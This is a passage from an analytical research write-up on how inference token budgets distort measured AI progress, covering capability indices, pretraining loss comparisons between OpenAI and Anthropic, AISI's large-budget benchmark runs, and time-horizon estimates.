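Ho and colleagues treat a reasoning model at a given setting like any other model, so when they fit capability to training compute, gains from longer thinking count as algorithmic progress.

A rough version of the calculation shows where their sixfold figure comes from. The best models improved by about 0.55 capability units a year. If k, the slope on training compute, is 0.168, training compute alone would have to grow 26-fold a year (e^(0.55 / 0.168)) to produce that gain. It grew about 4.1-fold, so something else has to account for the remaining factor of 6.4. The result is very sensitive to k. The remaining factor is 24 at the lowest slope among the three LLaMA families and 3.8 at the highest.

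Growth in thinking budgets is part of this remainder. Based on the rough rate from the comparison of Claude models, ten times the tokens is worth about 2.7 times the training compute, or about 4 points on the index.

| Yearly growth in tokens per task | Equivalent growth in training compute | Algorithmic progress left at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.4-fold |
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 4.8-fold |
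| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.4-fold |
| 80-fold | 6.4 | None |

Market data give some idea of how fast the number of tokens used per task has grown. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated what buyers paid for AI output of constant quality in 2025 and 2026. The price per token roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens. Together, these results suggest that tokens per task at least doubled each year. Evaluators who run each new model at its highest setting may have seen faster growth than ordinary buyers.

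If tokens grew between 2-fold and 10-fold a year, the sixfold estimate shrinks to between 2.4-fold and 4.8-fold at a constant budget. This correction is substantial but smaller than the uncertainty about k. Growing budgets could explain the whole estimate only if tokens had increased about 80-fold a year, far faster than any growth in Zhu's data.

The correction also affects forecasts. Ho and colleagues extended the trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028, which adds 1.65 units in three years. They warn that this extrapolation ignores what drives the trend. If 0.16 of the 0.55 has come from tenfold yearly growth in tokens, and that growth stops, the three-year gain falls to about 1.2 units, even if training compute and methods keep improving as before.

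### Faster growth after April 2024

The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterward. At 4 points per tenfold increase, tokens per task would have to grow about 60-fold every year to produce just the extra 7 points a year.

A single large increase is more plausible, since the first reasoning models generated far more text than their predecessors. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 128.3 points and o1 (December 2024) scores 142.3. If longer thinking accounted for 50 to 92 percent of that 14-point gain, as the estimates for Claude suggest, it added 7 to 13 points. An extra 7 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025 comes to about 12 points. So longer thinking in this one step could account for more than half of the additional growth over that period, and possibly all of it.

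But growth stayed above the old rate once models were thinking. From o1 in December 2024 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose from 142.3 to 154.0, or almost 13 points a year, which is about 5 more than the old pace. A yearly doubling of tokens would account for 1.2 of those 5 points, and a yearly tenfold increase for about 4.

In late 2026 the LessWrong user nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the break in the industry-wide trend reflected a break at OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and then set most of the records, so the trend for the best model nearly matched the trend for OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their improvement sped up in late 2025, also by about a factor of two, and they took the lead.

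Many people attribute the later change to AI agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. In that case, each developer had one doubling, rather than the frontier having two.

The values in Epoch AI's table allow a simple check, using pairs of models on either side of each developer's move to reasoning:

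| Developer | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before | GPT-3.5, March 2022 (118.6) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.3) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI, after | o1, December 2024 (142.3) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (152.0) | 9.9 |
| Anthropic, before | Claude 2, July 2023 (119.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.1) | 11.6 |
| Anthropic, after | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (141.6) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (149.9) | 11.1 |

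Scores jumped by 14 points at OpenAI and 7.5 at Anthropic when their models began to think at length. After that, OpenAI's scores rose twice as fast as before, while Anthropic's rose at the same rate as before. A one-time increase in thinking budgets would be enough to explain Anthropic's pattern but not OpenAI's, where nostalgebraist's emphasis on reinforcement learning looks right. The table is weak evidence, however, because an error of 3 points in one score, which is within Epoch AI's error bars, would change Anthropic's later rate by 4 points a year.

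Anthropic's speed-up is clear in scores from 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes charts that Anthropic released in December. It gives scores of 169.9 for Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 179.4 for Fable 5.2, released less than six months later. At the rates in the table, Anthropic's models would have needed about ten months to gain those 9.5 points. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, so they don't match Epoch AI's scale exactly.

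### Pretraining loss, which thinking time can't change

One way to check how much of such gains comes from better base models is to compare pretraining loss, which depends on neither reinforcement learning nor a thinking budget. OpenAI uses the equivalent term log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce it.

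Developers rarely publish such figures for their best models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published them for models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, including limits they would not cross until they can monitor their models well enough. Two weeks later, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses and arguing against relying on loss alone.

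Kaplan's argument rests on the following comparison, with index values from AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two developers measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same developer. Epoch AI's own index values for the OpenAI models are within about 3 points of Anthropic's.

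GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their index values span 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss puts a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound.

The 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 combines the effects of what o1 learned and the extra tokens it used, though it is often attributed to reinforcement learning. The two effects can't be separated using loss, because neither changes it.

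The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than the June version, with the same loss and no extended thinking mode, which suggests that better post-training alone raised the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could think at length, gained another 7.6 points. This comparison doesn't hold tokens fixed, since the visible answers may also have changed in length.

Budgets also complicate comparisons between the two developers. Anthropic ran its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at publicly available ones. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. At 4 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a budget about six times as large would produce that 3-point lead.

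Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which confirms that pretraining contributed little for almost three years. OpenAI's index value rose from 125.8 to 152.0 over that period. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A fit of the index to training compute would have to assign most of those 26 points to the intercept.

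Better base models arrived at around the same time as Anthropic's speed-up in 2026, so nostalgebraist's explanation is at best incomplete for Anthropic. The loss of its models fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2 later that year. Neither longer thinking nor reinforcement learning can have caused that improvement.

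### When loss sped up and the index did not

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models also began to fall faster in 2026. The evaluation group METR examined the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed set of text from its codebase that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index.

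Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a later METR note, which suggests that differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain why loss departs from its trend while the index doesn't. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a less heavily reviewed format than its usual reports.

The equation with an interaction term shows how this might work. Suppose capability at the best setting is the sum of a starting level, which improves as loss falls, and a gain from thinking. In an invented example, the starting level rises by 2 points a year in the first period and the gain from thinking rises by 8. In the second period, the starting level rises by 8 points a year and the gain from thinking by 2. The index grows by 10 points a year throughout, even though the part that depends on loss has sped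 up fourfold. This version of the hypothesis requires the two changes to offset each other almost exactly, which would be quite a coincidence. Running the same models at several budgets would test it. If it is right, the acceleration should appear at small budgets and fade at large ones.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a simpler explanation for the loss curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The early data fit this account. Loss dropped from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, models that Epoch AI dates a year apart, and then hardly moved. The slow trend before 2026 is therefore an average of one fast year and a long plateau. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, the fall averages about 0.04 a year. That makes the change after February 2026 look much more like catching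 up, though it doesn't explain why the index failed to accelerate as much.

Some of the discrepancy may come from the measurements. Mowshowitz reports concerns that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

Loss also doesn't convert into index points at a fixed rate. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added 50 points. The actual gain was 27, including any benefit from better reinforcement learning and longer thinking. A forecaster can use loss to study pretraining without accounting for inference budgets, but still needs the index, or something like it, to predict what the finished model can do.

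### Errors in the training compute column

Missing inference budgets distort the capability side of the fit, and the training compute side is also in doubt. Kaplan's article says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models are typically too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

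If the estimate of a model's training compute is three times too high, the fit predicts an index score about 4.4 points higher than it would from the true compute, and the model's methods appear three times less efficient than they are. Random errors of about a factor of three in either direction make the fitted slope too shallow. For models whose true training compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the slope would fall from 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute to about 7.5.

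Ho and colleagues' slope k avoids this problem because it comes from the LLaMA models, for which Meta published training details. Their estimate of algorithmic progress still depends on how fast compute grew among the leading models. In the rough calculation above, 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute left a factor of 6.4 for algorithmic progress. If compute really grew only threefold a year, because the overestimates grew over time, that factor is 8.8. Correcting for tenfold yearly growth in tokens then reduces it to 3.3.

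## Seven benchmarks run at very large token budgets

To find out whether newer models make better use of extra tokens, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several generations of models on the same tasks over the same wide range of budgets, and published the results in June 2026. McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The six models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and all ran at high reasoning effort in the same software on five benchmarks. The team added data from two cybersecurity suites that AISI had already run under similar rules, one with ten models and the other with five.

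| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Completes jobs at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes real software so that it passes tests | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves very hard mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Answers medical questions, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
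| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert-level questions without tools | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Breaks into small systems to find a hidden "flag" | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

A model can't fit 10 million tokens in its context window, which holds only a few hundred thousand. So whenever a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. To prevent loops, a second model ended the run after three or more equivalent submissions in a row.

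On the five main benchmarks, each model did five runs of every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. All the cybersecurity runs included this feedback.

The token caps count the history that a model rereads at every turn. If the history grows evenly up to 130,000 tokens between summaries, an average turn rereads 65,000 tokens, and 10 million tokens last for about 150 turns. The model could think for at most 16,000 tokens per turn. Rereading takes far less compute than 2N operations per token when the developer stores the results of processing earlier text, as most do. These totals are therefore a poor measure of inference compute in FLOP.

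### A curve that cannot fall

For run i, let sᵢ be the best score among all its submissions, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's curve is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the benchmark's curve is the average over all runs. Suppose a model makes five runs and finds the right answer after 0.4 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens in three of them, and never in the other two. Its curve steps up to 20, 40 and 60 percent at those three points.

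This capability curve cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later submits something worse. Under the definition Hariri and colleagues use, a curve can fall when a model abandons a right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The left end of the curve may also not show how a model would perform with a small budget, since a model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently from one that was a tenth of the way through a run.

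### Gains past the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues needed a normal token budget for each benchmark to measure how much a normal evaluation misses. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they used their own runs to convert time and turn limits into tokens, then measured the gain from the top of the resulting range. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of orders of magnitude between the normal and very large budgets.

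| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain and spread across models (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
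| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little headroom. For TerminalBench, that is true only within the narrow range they measured, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. Its score was rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in tokens as FrontierMath's, by roughly 0.4 in log-odds compared with 0.5. Both rates are close to the 0.36 of the o3 preview on ARC-AGI.

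The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so some models benefited far more than others. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, which makes the average gain of 11.7 points equal to about one and a half problems. Newer models may have seen some of these problems in training, because all 12 come from the public set.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools and could think for only 16,000 tokens at a time, so most of the gain beyond 64,000 tokens must come from submitting more answers. The average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, where nobody tells a model that its answer to an expert's question is wrong.

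The gain per tenfold increase in tokens, c, ranges from almost nothing to about 12 points across these benchmarks, so its value for any composite index depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

### Where the curves flatten

To decide whether a curve was still rising when a run hit its limit, McFadyen and colleagues calculated

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log(2),

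with the logarithm to base 10. This gives points per tenfold increase, and they count anything under 1 as a plateau. By this rule all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million. AISI had reported earlier that about 8 percent of its cyber tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. FrontierMath split by age: Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models, flattened early, while the later ones generally kept rising.

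The threshold of one point per tenfold increase in token budget is very low for samples of this size, since it equals 0.3 points over the last doubling. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs per condition, so a single success during that doubling adds 1.7 points, a growth rate of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. One run can therefore determine whether a result counts as a plateau or as continued growth. Even on the larger benchmarks, two or three such successes among several hundred runs are enough to exceed the threshold.

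Some plateaus also come from the rule against repetition. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 69 percent of runs ended in a correct answer, 31 percent ended because the model kept submitting the same thing, and only 0.3 percent used up their 30 million tokens. Hardly any runs were still going near the token limit, so the curve had almost no chance to rise there. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about what a model that kept trying new approaches could do with 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also note that weak scaling under their protocol doesn't rule out larger gains under another. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback exhausted the budget.

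### What improved from one generation to the next

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves tasks that older ones never solved, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the median number of output tokens in the successful runs.

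They regressed each measure on release date, scaled so that the oldest model on a benchmark is at 0 and the newest at 1, with an adjustment for task difficulty. The coefficients translate into these changes from oldest to newest, for a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
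| Cyber CTFs | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. The table as a whole fits that conclusion, but a 75 percent cut in tokens within a year is still substantial. Part of the cut could arise because the models don't all solve the same tasks, but it was still 60 percent on the 27 cyber tasks that every model solved.

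A fixed token cap also makes gains in reach hard to distinguish from gains in efficiency. If an old model needs 15 million tokens for a job and a new one needs 8 million, a cap of 10 million makes the efficiency gain look like a gain in reach. This matters most on TerminalBench, where many runs hit the limit, and much less on FrontierMath, where nearly all the failures ended in repeated answers with tokens left.

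Progress was also uneven across tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Second tries, feedback and parallel attempts

Letting a model submit more than once raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). Three submissions were enough for 90 percent of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. Any correct submission counts, so these gains are achievable in practice only if someone can pick out the right answer afterward.

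Feedback on correctness made a statistically clear difference to eventual success on only two benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 with feedback and 13 without. This result is more modest than the one in *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, whose 2025 experiments found significant gains for every model from perfect checkers or strong feedback. Agents in 2026 can often run code and test their own work, which probably makes outside feedback less valuable. Users with automatic tests or a proof checker can still provide that feedback, but a doctor with a difficult case usually can't.

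The same token budget can also be split into several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
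| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

HealthBench scores barely improve with a longer run but rise 28 points with parallel runs. Some of that gain is probably grading noise. The language model that graded the answers differed from two stronger judges by a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because scores are too low as often as too high. That holds for an average, but the best of ten noisy scores will tend to be too high. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, since the same grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check.

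On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million.

### Why AISI later reported 25 percent

AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This seems to contradict the study's own gains on those benchmarks, which were 1.3 and 0.3 points.

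Most of the difference comes from where the figures start. The study's TerminalBench figure covers only the last stretch, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, and its SWE-Bench Pro figure starts at 16 million, above the range AISI described.

The 25 percent also seems to be a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. AISI gives a corresponding figure of about 22 percent for mathematics and academic tasks, and names Humanity's Last Exam with a budget of up to 5 million tokens. But the average score on that benchmark rose only 11.9 points from 64,000 tokens onward, so it can't have risen 22 points from 1 million onward if AISI used the same runs. On FrontierMath, the study's average score rose 11.7 points, from about 51 to 62.5 percent, a relative gain of 23 percent. If the 25 percent for TerminalBench is also relative, the score rose from about 53 percent at 1 million tokens to 66 percent at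 10 million, or 13 points.

For TerminalBench, 13 points is the better estimate of what a typical published result leaves out. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to a 3.3-hour time limit, the longest for any task on the benchmark. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the study's range of usual budgets starts at about 0.9 million tokens.

### Scaling past what the model met in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, November 2026) offers a reason why some curves keep rising. During reinforcement learning, a model uses at most a certain amount of compute on any one task. Some models stop improving once they pass that amount, but others continue to improve well beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

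A single enormous practice task shouldn't count, because the model would learn little from it. Tillman therefore sets the boundary N so that 99 percent of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. Two numbers describe what happens past N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares actual performance with a curve f that fits the results below N and continues past it:

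performance at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose a model was trained with up to 100,000 tokens per task, scores 60 percent at that length, and has been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At 1 million tokens, f predicts 70 percent. If the model scores 65 percent, then p is 0.5. If it stops improving at 2 million tokens, its ceiling is 20.

Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek's R1 barely extrapolated, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in domains such as mathematics and cybersecurity where a model can recognise partial progress. Researchers who train small models had been working on the same problem. *e3* (2025) tested several open reasoning models on AIME problems and found that accuracy generally levelled off at about 16,000 tokens and rose little more by 32,000. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) aims to train a model on short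 budgets so that it keeps improving on much longer ones.

The FrontierMath curves fit Tillman's dates. The models whose curves flattened early came out in May and August 2025, and those whose curves generally kept rising came out from November 2025 on. The comparison with parallel runs is better evidence of skill at long runs, because a curve can also rise if a model just makes one fresh attempt after another. The three newest models on FrontierMath did better with one long run than with ten short ones, so they must have been building on work from earlier in the run.

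TerminalBench and the Cyber CTFs fit less well, since even the oldest models were still improving on them at the cap. Nobody outside the laboratories knows N for any of these models. Developers may have taught the newer ones to extrapolate, or just trained them on longer tasks, which raises N. Either would make a curve flatten later.

### What goes into the interaction term

In the interaction term h · x · z, the coefficient h measures how much more a model gains from extra tokens (z) when it has more training compute (x). McFadyen and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that some such term exists, but they can't estimate h. They had no figures for training compute and ordered the models by release date, so their results support a term in release date times tokens. Release date and training compute can diverge widely. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,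 so the change between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 probably came from later training.

Even that term is less certain than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues measured each curve's slope from the point where the model first passed 5 percent to the point where the curve flattened or the run reached its cap. They then computed the rank correlation between slope and release date, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 on the Cyber CTFs, 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to 0 on the other two. With six models, a random order would produce a correlation of 0.6 or more about 7 percent of the time.

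The slopes are also in percentage points, which makes gains look larger for models in the middle of the S-curve. Gains from 10 to 20 percent and from 40 to 60 percent are both 0.81 in log-odds, but the second is twice as large in percentage points. On the Cyber CTFs, the correlation of release date with final score is 0.94 as well, so the slope there may add little information beyond the final score.

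Evidence on training compute itself comes from families of models that share a recipe. The two gpt-oss models that Ruiloba Portilla compared had different slopes, but the direction of the difference depended on the benchmark. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, studied open models of several sizes that had learned to reason from R1's output. On arithmetic and algorithmic puzzles, the larger models solved harder cases, with diminishing returns to size. Token use grew with puzzle size in much the same way for every model, which is not very surprising because they all learned from the same teacher model.

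If Tillman is right, a product of x and z is the wrong shape in any case. Let n be the logarithm of the model's training boundary N, on the same scale as z. Below the ceiling, the equation becomes

capability = a + b · x + c · min(z, n) + p · c · max(z − n, 0).

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds c points up to the boundary and p · c points after it. In an invented case, c = 4, p = 0.25, and two models have boundaries at 100,000 and 10 million tokens. Between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, both gain 4 points. Between 100,000 and 10 million, the older model gains 2 more points and the newer one gains 8. Over the whole range, the average slopes are 2 and 4 points per tenfold increase. If the newer model also has ten times the training compute, a fit with the product term will give h = 2, although training compute had no effect on either slope. An evaluator who stopped at 100,000 tokens would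 get h = 0.

This shape would also explain why, in the public data, Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend over time in slopes fitted only up to the token count with the highest score, while that token count generally grew from one half-year to the next. Curves with the same slope and a later bend would produce both results. The steeper slopes that McFadyen and colleagues found on three benchmarks are harder to explain this way, because their measure also stops where a curve flattens. The S-curve may still account for part of the steepening.

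The two forms make different predictions for a model that had a very large pretraining run but practiced only on short tasks. A fit with h · x · z predicts that the model will gain more from 10 million tokens than any smaller model, while a fit with a boundary at n and a low p predicts that it will gain little from most of those tokens.

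## Time horizons measured under two token caps

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete. Long tasks take many tokens, so a token limit affects the time horizon more directly than it affects most benchmark scores. In July 2026 AISI estimated horizons on its cybersecurity tasks at limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The higher limit gave longer horizons and made the frontier appear to advance faster. This apparent rate matters to forecasters who use the horizon's doubling time to estimate when AI will automate research.

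### How to fit a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits an S-curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write this curve as

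log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate q is the length at which the curve passes through q:

log₂(horizon) = (α − logit(q)) / β.

At a 50 percent success rate the logit is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80 percent the logit is 1.39. If β were 0.6, for example, the 80 percent horizon would be 2.3 doublings (1.39 / 0.6) shorter than the 50 percent horizon. A model that completes half of 5-hour tasks would then complete 80 percent of 1-hour tasks and 20 percent of 25-hour tasks.

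These percentages are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not measure how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person takes.

Forecasters estimate the rate of progress by plotting the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Equal steps on that plot don't always mean equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold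 increases.

The equation and Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition of a horizon both start from the probability that a model solves a task. That probability depends on how long the evaluator lets the model run, but neither the equation nor the definition contains a token budget. If the evaluator changes the cap, α and β change, and the result appears in the fit as a different level of ability.

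### Why the longest tasks run out of tokens first

AISI looked for the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each task. It used 211 of METR's software tasks, which 20 models had attempted, and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, which 11 models had attempted. In both sets this minimum rose with human time t roughly as

fewest tokens ∝ t^γ, with γ between 0.7 and 1.0.

A task eight times as long needs eight times as many tokens at γ = 1 and 4.3 times as many at γ = 0.7.

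AISI illustrates the law with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise faster than the stated exponents allow. Under the law, an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but going from thousands to millions requires an increase of at least 100 times. The examples may describe typical runs, which use more tokens than the most token-efficient successful ones.

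The estimated exponent is also biased. More models solve the short tasks than the long ones, so the minimum token count for short tasks comes from more successful runs and tends to be low, which makes the exponent too high. But tasks that no model solved within the cap are missing from the data, and if they needed the most tokens, leaving them out makes the exponent too low.

A hypothetical model illustrates how a token cap changes the success curve. With unlimited tokens, its 80 percent horizon is 8 hours and its β is 0.6. Its successful runs use a median of 1 million tokens per hour of human work, and about two-thirds fall within a factor of three of that median.

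| Human time for the task | Success, no cap | Success, 50 million tokens | Success, 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 96% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 76% | 12% |
| 16 hours | 69% | 58% | 3% |

The smaller cap hardly affects success on the 15-minute tasks but eliminates most successes on tasks of 4 hours or longer. Success falls to 80 percent at a task length of about 6.6 hours with the larger cap and about 53 minutes with the smaller one, so the horizon differs by a factor of 7.5 for the same trained model.

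Suppose an older model uses tokens at the same rate as the newer one but has an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes without a cap. Its horizon is about 23 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 30 minutes with a cap of 50 million. From the older model to the newer one, the horizon doubles 1.2 times under the small cap and 3.7 times under the large one. A low cap therefore slows the measured trend even if the newer model is no better at using tokens, because the newer model attempts longer tasks before failing for reasons other than the cap.

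### What AISI measured

The doubling time of 4.7 months comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI estimated it in February 2026 from the best models since late 2024, using 80 percent horizons and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored well above the trend.

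AISI found that the trend for models released in the year before July 2026 was about 60 percent steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million. Dividing the 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 to match the steeper trend gives 2.9 months. This figure is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers an earlier period and leaves out the two models that beat the trend.

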